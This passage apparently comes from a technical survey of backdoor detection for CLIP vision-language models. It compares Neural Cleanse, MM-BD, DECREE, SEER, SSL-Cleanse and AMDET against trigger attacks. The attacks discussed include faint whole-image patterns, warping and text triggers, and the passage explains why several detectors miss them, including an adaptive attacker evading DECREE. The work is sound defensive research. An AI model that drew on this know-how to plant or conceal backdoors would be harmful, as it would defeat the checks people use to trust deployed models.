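The claim is correct for models that write free sentences. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD recognise a target by comparing it with all the other classes, and nobody can list all the sentences a model might write. Zhu and colleagues, for example, describe a captioning model that mentions an airplane whenever the trigger is in the image. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so an examiner with the weights could search for a trigger that makes one chosen sentence likely, but couldn't compare that sentence with all the others.

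Activation clustering fails on most CLIP systems mainly because of their training data, not their output. CLIP learned from captioned images, and the captions are too varied to form large groups like those in a labelled dataset. Zhu and colleagues reject the method because it needs poisoned data.

Prompt tuning does use class labels, but in the situation Jindal and colleagues study, the outside firm adds the triggers itself and the customer never sees the altered images. Even an examiner who had those images would probably learn little from clustering their embeddings, because the embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlap. The vectors that the prompt network produces would be better to cluster, because those for triggered images form tight clusters.

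### What the label list changes

In a zero-shot classifier, the label list determines which backdoors a detector can find. Neural Cleanse and ABS, another detector for ordinary classifiers, both missed the backdoor in Feng and colleagues' encoder when the classifier had no class for the target. ABS gave a score of 1.00 when the target was among the classes, and 0.44 and 0.36 when it was not, against a threshold of 0.88. Neither detector picked up a shift towards the remaining class closest to the missing target, which the trigger might be expected to cause.

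A target label missing from the examiner's list may matter less if the classifier will only ever use that list, because it then can't give the attacker's chosen answer. The omission matters a great deal if users can add labels later. An examiner who has the text encoder can therefore test a longer list than the one in use, but this takes more computing time and creates two further problems.

Some texts can attract many images even when the model has no backdoor. Ren and colleagues searched for the words that would lower accuracy most when added to a list of labels. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family) to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 52.7 percentage points. If a clean model already assigns many images to such a text, Neural Cleanse will need only a small mask to move the rest there, and it may wrongly report the text as a backdoor's target.

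The other problem is that near-synonyms split the probability. Suppose a trigger gives every image a similarity of 0.35 to "truck", 0.34 to "lorry" and 0.22 to "ship", and the scale is 100. Adding "lorry" to a list that already has the other two lowers the probability of "truck" from above 0.99999 to 0.73, although the backdoor is exactly as strong. Small differences between images will also cause some of them to be classified as "lorry". Neural Cleanse requires more than 99% of the images to be classified as the class it is testing, so it may need a larger mask to separate the two words, which makes the mask look less suspicious.

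Zhu and colleagues saw a similar confusion between related words when they searched CLIP's whole vocabulary. Their backdoor's target was "basketball", but for one of the six trigger sizes they tested, the search ranked "nba" first and "basketball" second. An examiner can reduce this confusion by removing a label's close synonyms from the list while testing that label. Sun and colleagues also warn that a backdoor in CLIP may affect several labels, which makes the target harder to single out.

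Even without synonyms, the classes in a CLIP classifier can lie very close together. Ren and colleagues found that an image's similarity to its correct text exceeded its highest similarity to a wrong text by a median of only 0.005. Longer class lists make this worse. With a list of five insects, one CLIP model classified 81.2% of insect images correctly, but only 57.0% when the other 95 classes of CIFAR-100 were added. The size of the drop depends on the subject, and accuracy on flowers hardly changed.

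This crowding could make it harder for Neural Cleanse to single out a backdoor's target, because a small change may be enough to move an image into any class. Detectors made for CLIP have trouble with crowded lists too. CLIP-Inspector misjudged three of its 50 test models, all on datasets of aircraft types, textures or satellite images, whose classes are hard to tell apart.

Very short lists cause a different problem, which follows from the detectors' formulas. With two labels, the median mask size is halfway between the two sizes, so the MAD equals each mask's distance from the median. The anomaly index is then always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one mask is. Neural Cleanse can therefore never flag a classifier that only chooses between two labels, such as "a safe image" and "an unsafe image". MM-BD also fails, because after it sets aside the larger margin, it has only one value from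 which to estimate what is normal. Adding unrelated texts to the list during the test would give both detectors more values to compare.

### How wording limits MM-BD's margins

MM-BD looks for a class with an unusually large margin over its closest competitor. In CLIP, the meanings of the labels limit this margin. The limit below is derived from the formulas, not measured.

Take two labels *c* and *k*, and leave out the temperature for now. The gap between their similarities to an image is

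$$u(x)^\top t_c - u(x)^\top t_k = u(x)^\top (t_c - t_k) \leq \lVert t_c - t_k \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\,t_c^\top t_k}$$

The inequality holds because $u(x)$ has length 1, and the dot product of a unit vector with another vector cannot exceed the other vector's length. The last step holds because both text embeddings also have length 1, so $t_c^\top t_k$ is their cosine similarity. The gap for any image is therefore at most 0.447 when the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and at most 0.894 when their similarity is 0.6.

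MM-BD measures the gap to the highest-scoring competitor, so a class's most similar label sets the limit on its margin:

$$r_c \leq \min_{k \neq c} \sqrt{2 - 2\,t_c^\top t_k}$$

Suppose a list contains "truck", "lorry", "ship" and "bird". The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has 0.6. The formula limits the margins of "truck" and "lorry" to 0.447, and those of "ship" and "bird" to 0.894. The exact limits are lower, about 0.43 for "truck" and "lorry" and 0.77 for "ship" and "bird", because a single image embedding must achieve the margin over all three other classes at once.

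The unequal limits could hide a backdoor. If "truck" is the target, its margin cannot exceed 0.43, while "ship" may well have a larger margin without any backdoor. MM-BD tests only the largest margin, so in that case it would not test "truck".

A label list of nine dog breeds and "ship" could also cause a false alarm. The breeds would have low limits and "ship" a high one, so "ship" might stand out in a clean model. Wang and colleagues trained a clean classifier to have an abnormally large margin for one class, and MM-BD flagged it with a *p*-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. They considered this harmless in practice because an honest developer would not train a model that way. With CLIP, however, an honest developer might produce a similar imbalance just by choosing the labels.

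Putting the temperature back does not help, because it multiplies every margin by the same factor. The Gamma distribution that MM-BD fits to the margins scales by that factor too, so the *p*-value stays the same.

CLIP scales every image embedding to length 1, which may also weaken the signal that MM-BD relies on. Wang and colleagues attribute the large margin of a backdoor's target to neurons with abnormally large activations, which raise the target's logit. Larger activations can keep raising a logit in an ordinary classifier, but in CLIP they can only change the embedding's direction. A backdoor in the image encoder may let MM-BD's search get closer to the limit on the target's margin, but it cannot raise that limit, which depends only on the texts.

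Prompt tuning changes the limits by moving the text embeddings. Ren and colleagues measured the spread of the text embeddings for the CIFAR-100 classes as the logarithm of the average of $e^{-2d^2}$, where *d* is the distance between two embeddings. One CLIP model scored −0.97 with hand-written prompts and −3.16 with prompts learned by CoOp. If all the embeddings were equally far apart, these values would correspond to distances of about 0.70 and 1.26, so the learned prompts leave considerably more room for large margins.

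In CoCoOp, the prompts also depend on the image, so a trigger can move the text embeddings apart and raise the limit. MM-BD's signal might therefore be stronger for a backdoor in the prompt network than in the image encoder.

An examiner would have to measure how close a search over pixels comes to these limits. Calculating the limits from the text embeddings takes almost no computing time, so an examiner can do that before running MM-BD on a zero-shot classifier. If the limits differ widely between labels, an unusually large margin may only mean that a label has no close neighbours.

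## How the older detectors perform when run on CLIP

In the largest published test on CLIP, Neural Cleanse separated backdoored models from clean ones no better than guessing. A related detector, Pixel Backdoor, found more than half of the attackers' target classes but also flagged many harmless ones. In a separate test, MM-BD caught about half of the backdoored models. The evidence comes from only a few experiments, mostly on prompt-tuned classifiers, so it is weaker for zero-shot ones.

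### Classifiers built on one backdoored encoder

In the earliest relevant test, Feng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on the same encoder. Instead of CLIP, they used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, with a backdoor that targeted the digit one. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the digit classifier, with an anomaly index of 2.18 against a threshold of 2, but missed it in the other two, which had no class for the target.

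The one successful detection is weak evidence. The index was 2.18, only just above the threshold, even though the trigger worked on every test image in the digit classifier, which made the case about as easy as possible. Clean models can also pass the threshold, as they did in 28% of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 trials, and we can't tell from one backdoored encoder how often a clean one would score as high.

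The two misses are also hard to interpret because the three classifiers differed in more than whether the target was missing. They used different images, and the traffic-sign classifier had 43 classes while the others had ten. A cleaner test would remove the digit one from the digit classifier's list and repeat the scan. But ABS, the other detector tested, gave the same pattern of results, so the missing target is still the most likely explanation.

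### Fifty prompt-tuned CLIP models

Jindal and colleagues ran the main comparison on CLIP. For each of ten image datasets, they used CoCoOp to prompt-tune one clean classifier and four backdoored ones, each with a different attack, for a total of 10 clean and 40 backdoored models. They kept both encoders frozen, so every backdoor was in the small network that adjusts the prompts to the image.

The four attacks use very different triggers. BadCLIP adds a faint pattern to the whole image that changes no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Blended mixes in visible noise, and WaNet warps the image slightly. SIBA makes faint changes to 1,600 pixels, about 3% of the image.

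The detectors had white-box access and 1,000 unlabelled photographs that belonged to none of the tested classes. They searched at most 50 candidate classes per model, always including the attacker's target. Jindal and colleagues kept Neural Cleanse's original loss and its automatic adjustment of the size penalty.

They treated Pixel Backdoor as the best existing detector of this type. It also searches for a trigger for each class, but without a mask. It optimises how much to add to or subtract from each pixel and counts how many values it has to change. A class that needs unusually few changes is suspicious.

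The comparison measured two things. AUROC shows how well a detector's highest class score separates backdoored models from clean ones. The F1 score shows how well the detector picks out the target class:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of targets the detector flagged, *FP* the number of harmless classes it flagged, and *FN* the number of targets it missed. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. On the food dataset, Neural Cleanse flagged two of the four targets and 21 harmless classes, so its F1 was 4 / (4 + 21 + 2), or 0.15.

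Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495 and an average F1 of 0.06. Pixel Backdoor had an AUROC of 0.687 and an average F1 of 0.42. CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues designed for CLIP-based classifiers, had an AUROC of 0.973.

| Dataset | Classes searched per model | Neural Cleanse: targets found (of 4) | Neural Cleanse: harmless classes flagged | Pixel Backdoor: targets found (of 4) | Pixel Backdoor: harmless classes flagged |
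|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 50 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 50 | 0 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Food101 | 50 | 2 | 21 | 3 | 8 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 1 | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Flowers102 | 50 | 0 | 37 | 3 | 7 |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 50 | 0 | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 50 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
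| All | | 4 of 40 | 140 | 24 of 40 | 55 |

Neural Cleanse's four correct targets are almost no evidence that it can detect backdoors in CLIP, because flagging the same number of classes at random would have found two or three. Pixel Backdoor's 24 correct targets are evidence that it can, since random flagging would have found only one or two.

Pixel Backdoor was less convincing at deciding whether a model had a backdoor at all. Its AUROC of 0.687 is just inside the range of about 0.30 to 0.70 that random guessing would score in 95% of such experiments with only ten clean models.

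Changing the threshold would not fix Neural Cleanse. Jindal and colleagues report that the highest anomaly score per model averaged 8.87 for clean models, more than four times the threshold of 2, and between 9.92 and 10.77 for the four attacks. A threshold high enough to pass most clean models would therefore pass most backdoored ones as well. With Pixel Backdoor, the average was 3.20 for clean models and 8.70 for Blended, but 2.99 for WaNet, which is lower than for clean models.

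Neural Cleanse flagged 140 harmless classes, 121 in backdoored models and 19 in the ten clean ones. It therefore averaged about two false positives per clean model, while Pixel Backdoor averaged about one.

Dataset difficulty alone does not explain the false flags. Neural Cleanse flagged 21 harmless classes in each of the food and aircraft datasets, even though the clean models correctly classified 91% of food images and only 32% of aircraft images on classes left out of the tuning.

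Pixel Backdoor took eight hours to scan 50 classes on one A100 GPU, Neural Cleanse took six, and CLIP-Inspector took less than one.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older detectors. Jindal and colleagues, who ran it, also designed CLIP-Inspector, a competing method, and they used test images from outside the classifiers' own tasks. They checked that such images work nearly as well as in-task ones for CLIP-Inspector, but the same may not be true of Neural Cleanse.

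Some of the backdoors were also weak. SIBA's trigger worked on only 20% of ImageNet images, so missing that backdoor matters less. But even with SIBA excluded, Neural Cleanse found only four of the 30 remaining targets.

### Other tests on CLIP

Bai and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on prompt-tuned CLIP with the Caltech101 dataset and got very small anomaly scores for both clean and backdoored models. Similarly, in the comparison by Jindal and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged no harmless class on Caltech101 but missed three of the four targets. It therefore tends to miss backdoors on this dataset, rather than raise false alarms as it does on the flower dataset. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested Neural Cleanse on several models, including a CLIP image encoder with a trained classifier, and did not find it a reliable defence.

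*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that MM-BD flagged 40% to 60% of CLIP models with established backdoors and 10% of clean ones. It also reports that DECREE and SEER each caught between 20% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack.

According to the appendix, Liang and colleagues adapted MM-BD by using prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the label list and running 300 search steps from several random starts. To save time, they limited the classes with a setting of 954, which is the number of the target class, "banana". The description does not make clear which classes this setting kept. If it singled out the target, the test used knowledge that a real examiner would not have. If it kept only the classes numbered below 954, the search excluded the target.

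The figures are also imprecise. All the detection rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten models per attack. If so, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

It is also uncertain whether MM-BD was detecting the backdoors. In the same paper's zero-shot test, two of the attacks worked on fewer than 3% of triggered images, yet MM-BD flagged half of the models poisoned with each. Some other effect of the poisoned training may have raised the margins.

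MM-BD's modest results on CLIP are no worse than the 35% detection rate and 19% false-alarm rate that Yu and colleagues measured on ordinary classifiers, so they shouldn't be attributed to CLIP either.

Neural Cleanse can run on a zero-shot CLIP classifier with a backdoored image encoder, but no one appears to have published a test of this. No one appears to have published a test of MM-BD on prompt-tuned CLIP either. Activation clustering doesn't belong in these comparisons because it examines training data rather than finished models.

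### Why the detectors fail

Researchers have offered four explanations for these failures, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The older detectors may fail because the target is not on the list. Feng and colleagues' test supports this explanation, although their classifiers also differed in other ways. The explanation cannot account for the failures in the 50-model comparison, where every list included the target.

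**The search favours small triggers.** Jindal and colleagues argue that a detector with a size penalty makes extreme changes to a few pixels, so it cannot reconstruct a faint trigger that covers the whole image. The table shows their results for each attack alongside the size of the trigger each detector recovered on Caltech101. An image has 50,176 pixels and about 150,500 colour values.

| Model | Trigger | Neural Cleanse: targets found | Pixel Backdoor: targets found | Neural Cleanse: mask size on Caltech101 | Pixel Backdoor: values changed on Caltech101 |
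|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | – | – | 9,875 | 64,122 |
| WaNet | Slight bending of the whole image | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4,896 | 57,802 |
| BadCLIP | Faint pattern over the whole image | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3,836 | 35,026 |
| SIBA | Faint changes to 3% of pixels | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2,861 | 25,955 |
| Blended | Visible noise over the whole image | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 575 | 5,455 |

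The recovered triggers look different from the attacker's. Structural similarity, which measures how closely an altered image resembles the original (1 means identical), averaged 0.96 with BadCLIP's own trigger. It was 0.77 with the triggers Neural Cleanse recovered from the same models and 0.63 with those Pixel Backdoor recovered.

A detector can find a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger if a smaller pattern activates the same backdoor. Both detectors did best against Blended, even though its trigger covers the whole image, and on Caltech101 Neural Cleanse needed a mask of only about 1% of the image. Neural Cleanse found none of SIBA's targets, although SIBA changes few pixels and should suit a search for small triggers.

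The share of the image a trigger covers is therefore a poor guide to whether these detectors will find it. The type of trigger better fits Pixel Backdoor's results. It found every target with a visible trigger, 12 of 20 with faint triggers, and only 2 of 10 with triggers that bent the image. Bending moves the contents of each image, which a fixed set of additions and subtractions cannot reproduce.

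The mask sizes also suggest a problem with the outlier test. On Caltech101, the target class's mask was at most half as large in every backdoored model as in the clean one, so the backdoors did affect its size. But Neural Cleanse compares a class only with the other classes in the same model, and their masks varied widely in size. In the BadCLIP model, the target's mask size was 3,836, and the largest for any other class was about 17,500.

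Neural Cleanse flags a target only if its mask is at least about three times the MAD below the median. If the median in that model was 10,000, for example, the MAD would have to be below about 2,080 for the target to be flagged. Ordinary differences between classes can therefore hide the target even when its mask has shrunk. This evidence covers only one dataset, with one model per attack.

Jindal and colleagues instead conclude that Neural Cleanse treats clean and backdoored classes alike, because it finds a trigger that works more than 99% of the time for nearly every class. But Neural Cleanse adjusts its size penalty to reach that success rate for every class, so the useful information is in the size of the mask.

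The triggers in the 50-model comparison acted mainly on the text embeddings, which would defeat a detector that uses only image embeddings. This explains the failures of Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor less well, because they use the class scores, which change when either the text or the image embeddings change.

A direct test of this explanation would be to put the same trigger in the image encoder of one model and the prompt network of another, then run Neural Cleanse on both. Jindal and colleagues built three models with backdoored image encoders, but they reported only CLIP-Inspector's results on them. The explanation is therefore untested, at least for the older detectors.

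**Ordinary weaknesses can look like triggers.** Even a clean classifier can have universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make it misclassify most images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can mistake them for triggers. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, it found patterns with high success rates for classes that had no backdoor. One of the CIFAR-10 patterns looked like an airplane, and the model classified images with it as airplanes. The paper also warns that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real patch.

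The 19 classes that Neural Cleanse flagged in CLIP models without backdoors are consistent with this explanation. But a class can also stand out when the masks of the other classes happen to be close in size, so showing that adversarial patterns caused the false flags would require examining the recovered patterns class by class.

CLIP's text encoder has similar weaknesses. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang and colleagues searched OpenAI's original text encoder for a vector that would act like a trigger when inserted into a prompt. They found one that made the encoder ignore the rest of the prompt. With this vector inserted, an image generator produced nearly the same picture for prompts about different subjects.

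Nobody had planted this behaviour, and Wang and colleagues compare it to universal adversarial perturbations. They searched over text, so their finding does not directly explain Neural Cleanse's false alarms on images. But they had to add a separate check to their own detector to tell such natural weaknesses from planted backdoors.

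## Scanning CLIP's encoders without a list of classes

Three scanners check CLIP's encoders directly, so they don't need a list of classes. DECREE (2023) and SEER (2024) search for a trigger in the image encoder, and AMDET (December 2025) searches for one in the text encoder. In their original tests, they caught 89% to 99% of the backdoored models. But most of the image triggers in those tests were visible patches, and DECREE missed a trigger that covered the whole image. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) designed a fourth scanner, *SSL-Cleanse*, for attacks that DECREE misses, but they did not test it on CLIP.

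All four are model-level detectors that need white-box access.

| Scanner | Access | Data | Reported time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Image encoder | About 1,000 unlabelled images | 15 to 20 seconds, for small encoders that read 32-by-32-pixel images |
| SEER | Both encoders | 5,000 unlabelled images and CLIP's vocabulary | Under 10 minutes, for one CLIP model |
| AMDET | Text encoder, plus a trusted version of the same model | 4,000 ordinary prompts | About 5.6 minutes |
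| SSL-Cleanse | Image encoder | About 12,700 unlabelled images | About 20 minutes |

Each scanner checks only one encoder for a backdoor. Jindal and colleagues point out that such scanners rely on the encoder itself producing poisoned embeddings. All of the scanners therefore miss a backdoor in a part added to CLIP, such as CoCoOp's prompt network.

### DECREE: the smallest patch that makes all images alike

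In a backdoored image encoder, all triggered images get almost the same embedding, because the attacker trained the encoder to move them towards one target. Feng and colleagues measured this in encoders trained on CIFAR-10, not in CLIP, using 1,024 random images. In a clean encoder, the average cosine similarity between the images' embeddings was 0.22, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

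DECREE therefore searches for a small patch that makes the embeddings of all images alike. The examiner does not need to know the target, and one search covers the whole encoder, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one per class. With the same mask *m* and pattern Δ as in Neural Cleanse, DECREE solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(u(x'_p),\,u(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

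where $x'_p$ is image *p* with the candidate patch, $u$ gives its embedding, and *N* is the number of images in the batch. Even a clean encoder has a solution, since a patch that covers the whole image makes all the images identical. What distinguishes a backdoored encoder is how small the patch can be.

The formula above follows Neural Cleanse's convention, in which a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel. Feng and colleagues define 1 as keeping the pixel but still minimise the mask. Taken literally, their definition would favour the largest patch, so anyone reimplementing the method should use the convention given here.

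To compare encoders with different image sizes, DECREE divides the size of the mask by the size of the image. For an image of height *H* and width *W*, this gives the share of the image that the patch replaces:

$$\text{size ratio} = \frac{\lVert m \rVert_1}{H \times W}$$

DECREE flags an encoder if the ratio is below 0.1. The CLIP encoders in the tests take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the limit is about 5,000 pixels, or a square of roughly 71 by 71. The attacker's patch in those tests was 24 by 24 pixels, about 1.1% of the image, so DECREE could recover a patch with eight times the area of the real one and still flag the encoder.

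The recovered patch is often smaller than the real one, because the encoder learns only part of the trigger. On 32-by-32 images, a white patch that covered 19.1% of the image gave a ratio of only 0.049. Colour made more difference than size. White patches of 10 by 10 pixels gave a ratio of 0.037, but green and purple ones of the same size gave about 0.08, much closer to the threshold.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.998. Only 96 of the encoders were CLIP encoders, all ResNet-50s. Of these, 24 were clean and 72 were backdoored, with 12 for each combination of three targets and two types of attack.

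DECREE caught all 36 backdoored CLIP encoders whose target was an image and 33 of the 36 whose target was a text. The three it missed were among the 12 encoders with the target word "one". It also passed all 12 clean encoders in that test, so its accuracy there was 87.5%. Feng and colleagues explain that a text target consists of several captions containing the same word, so the triggered images cluster less tightly. A slightly higher threshold would have caught the three missed encoders, but an examiner would not know in advance that the target was a text.

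DECREE raised no false alarms on the 24 clean CLIP encoders, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%. The test also included only strong backdoors; for image targets, the attack success rate had to be at least 99%. The results therefore show how well DECREE catches the strong patch attacks known in 2023. In the later *BadCLIP++* comparison, it caught as few as 20% of the backdoored models for some attacks.

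DECREE worked without the encoder's training data in the original experiments, although *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes it as dependent on that data. Feng and colleagues scanned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with images from a different dataset, STL-10, and could still clearly separate the clean encoders from the backdoored ones. They also had to use outside images for CLIP, because OpenAI has not published its training data. The number of images mattered little; cutting it from 1,000 to 50 changed the size ratio for a backdoored encoder only from 0.037 to 0.034.

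Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how DECREE works. The attacker evaded detection, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. They conclude that it is hard to evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate, though a backdoor that works about 70% of the time is still serious.

### What DECREE misses

DECREE missed two of the three newer attacks that Feng and colleagues tried, CTRL and SSL-Backdoor. Both gave size ratios of about 0.23, well above the threshold. CTRL's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. In SSL-Backdoor, the attacker's only influence on training is to add a patch to some unlabelled images of the target class. Missing SSL-Backdoor matters less, because its trigger worked on fewer than 10% of images in that test.

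Feng and colleagues also tried two other kinds of trigger, one that warps the image and one that differs from image to image. Both had success rates of about 10%, and the researchers concluded that such triggers can hardly work on encoders trained without labels. However, Zhu and colleagues achieved a 97% success rate on CLIP with another trigger that covers the whole image, a blended-in cartoon picture.

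SSL-Cleanse targets both of the attacks that DECREE missed. It keeps Neural Cleanse's comparison between classes but uses clusters of similar images in place of classes:

1. Run unlabelled images through the encoder and group their embeddings with *k*-means.
2. For each cluster, search for a trigger that gives images from other clusters an embedding like those in this one. Do this twice, once for the trigger that covers the smallest area and once for the faintest.
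3. Flag the encoder if the trigger for any cluster is much smaller or fainter than the rest, using Neural Cleanse's anomaly index and its threshold of 2.

The second search is there for triggers like CTRL's, which cover the whole image but change each pixel very little.

The examiner must also choose the number of clusters. SSL-Cleanse tries several numbers and compares their silhouette scores, which measure how well the data points fit their clusters. On a dataset with 100 classes, a standard method of choosing from these scores gave 20 clusters. Zheng and colleagues averaged each score with its neighbours and got 100 clusters, which raised detection accuracy by 30 percentage points, to 80%.

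SSL-Cleanse tested its detector on 600 clean and 600 backdoored encoders, all with the small ResNet-18 architecture. Overall detection accuracy was 81.3%, with 78.5% for the SSL-Backdoor attack and 84.2% for the CTRL attack. False alarms were common, with 7 or 8 of every 50 clean encoders flagged on the 100-class dataset. The backdoors were moderately strong, with success rates between 32% and 82%, so they were harder to find than those in DECREE's main test.

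SSL-Cleanse would share a problem with label lists if used on CLIP, because a cluster can represent the attacker's target only if the examiner's sample contains images like it. CLIP's training images also cover an enormous range of subjects with no obvious number of clusters, whereas CIFAR-10 and the 100-class dataset divide neatly into classes.

### SEER: searching for the trigger and the target text together

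DECREE detects whether an encoder has a backdoor but does not identify the backdoor's target. SEER searches for both the trigger and the target text. It represents the unknown target as a vector $F$ in CLIP's shared embedding space and adjusts that vector along with the trigger, instead of trying texts one by one.

The search starts from the average embedding of all 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary, written $F_0$. Zhu and colleagues found that starting from a random vector often left the search stuck on a poor solution. SEER then minimises

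$$L(m,\Delta,F) = (1 - S) + \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert F - F_0 \rVert_2$$

where *S* is the average cosine similarity between $F$ and the embeddings of the images with the candidate trigger. The first term pulls the images and the target vector together, the second keeps the trigger small, and the third keeps the vector near the region where texts lie.

After each step, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to $F$, and the top entry is the suspected target. In one backdoored model with the target "airplane", the entry "airplanes" rose from rank 34,662 to first place after a single step, and related words filled much of the top 20. In the clean version of the model, the top entries were mostly unrelated to each other and kept changing.

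The decision depends on how similar the images and the vector become. SEER's anomaly index is

$$AI = -\ln(1 - S)$$

and it flags a model if the index is above 3. This corresponds to a similarity of 1 − e⁻³, or about 0.95. The logarithm spreads out values close to 1, so similarities of 0.93 and 0.985 become indices of about 2.7 and 4.2.

SEER and DECREE measure nearly the same thing. DECREE uses the average similarity over all pairs of images, which equals the squared length of their mean embedding if all the embeddings have length 1. SEER's *S* cannot exceed the length of that mean for any vector $F$, so an *S* of 0.95 implies an average similarity of at least 0.90. DECREE requires a similarity of 0.99 and measures how large the patch must be to reach it, while SEER penalises large patches and measures how high the similarity gets.

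$F$ can be a vector that no text produces, so a high index need not involve any real text. This may be why clean models also scored high, with average indices that correspond to similarities between 0.81 and 0.93.

Zhu and colleagues tested SEER on 50 clean and 50 backdoored CLIP models built on five image encoders. They had fine-tuned the backdoored models on captioned images, 1% of which were poisoned. SEER detected 46 of the 50 backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones.

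| Attack | Trigger | Target text | Backdoored models caught | Correct target found | Average index, clean | Average index, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 4-by-4 white square | beagle | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.35 | 3.86 |
| BadNet | 16-by-16 white square | basketball | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.63 | 4.20 |
| Blended | Picture blended over the whole image | bird | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.65 | 3.86 |
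| Dynamic | 16-by-16 patch in a random place | tent | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.78 | 4.34 |
| BadEncoder | 50-by-50 patch | stop | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2.32 | 3.25 |

The results for Blended show that a search with a size penalty can catch a backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image. BadEncoder was the hardest backdoor to detect, with an average index only slightly above the threshold.

SEER can also handle targets that are not single words. For the targets "stop sign" and "on a table", it detected the backdoored models and ranked "stop" and "table" first. With the target "%", the index was only 3.30. When a model had up to eight backdoors with different targets, SEER still flagged it but named only one target, so removing that backdoor may leave others in place.

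The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the method rarely raises them, because Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 after seeing the indices of their clean and backdoored models. They therefore could not test it independently on the same models. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, no false alarms among 50 models would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The comparison with other defences omits DECREE, which had appeared a year earlier, and the main text includes no test against an attacker who knows how SEER works. The experiments also don't cover warped images or faint patterns optimised for CLIP. In the later *BadCLIP++* comparison, SEER's detection rate, like DECREE's, varied between 20% and 100%.

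Several encoder defences published in 2026 check individual images instead of the whole model. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the encoder's embedding of an image with those from trusted encoders, and *DEFUSE* (2026) and *BackdoorIDS* also describe checks on incoming images. *EntropyScan* (2026) scans the model itself, but it is designed for complete models that answer in sentences. It caught about 97% of 96 backdoored models and flagged none of 96 clean ones.

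### AMDET: looking for a trigger in the text encoder

DECREE and SEER both search for image triggers, so they can't find a backdoor that responds to a word or phrase. AMDET, which Wang and colleagues describe in *Assimilation Matters*, searches the text encoder for such a backdoor. Checking the text encoder matters most for search engines and for classifiers whose users can write their own labels.

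AMDET relies on a side effect of text triggers. A text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. In a triggered prompt, these vectors become unusually similar to one another, an effect Wang and colleagues call feature assimilation. They compared 375 ordinary and 375 triggered prompts on each of three types of model. The average similarity between tokens in a triggered prompt was typically around 0.8, clearly higher than in ordinary prompts.

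The cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from others. In each layer, the encoder computes for token *i* a weighted mix of the other tokens' vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector that token *j* contributes, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. Most of the weight ordinarily goes to a marker at the start of the text, but in a triggered prompt it goes to the trigger. Almost every token then takes in mainly the trigger's vector, so the rest of the prompt has little effect.

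The opening marker also receives most of the weight, but it does not have the same effect. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the marker contributes a much shorter vector than the other tokens, while the trigger's vector is about as long as theirs. Suppose two tokens both take 90% of their mix from one shared token, each takes the other 10% from a different token, and the vectors of these three source tokens are at right angles to each other. If the vectors are equally long, the two mixes have a cosine similarity of 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.99. If the other two vectors are five times as long as the shared one, the similarity is only 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or 0.76.

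To find a trigger, AMDET would ideally try every possible phrase, but CLIP's vocabulary allows about 119 trillion sequences of just three tokens. It searches instead for a single vector *v* that has the effect of a trigger when placed directly after the opening marker. The vector does not have to match any word, so the search can change it in small steps. The loss, averaged over 4,000 ordinary prompts, is

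$$L(v) = -A(P_v) + \lambda \cos\big(f(P), f(P_v)\big) + \gamma \cos\big(f(P_v), g(P_v)\big)$$

where $P_v$ is the prompt *P* with the vector inserted, *A* is the average similarity between its tokens, *f* is the encoder under test and *g* is a trusted version of the same model. The first term makes the tokens alike. The second moves the prompt's embedding away from its original value, since a trigger should change the meaning. The third looks for behaviour that the trusted model does not share. The paper gives the two weights, λ and γ, as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another, so an examiner should check the published code.

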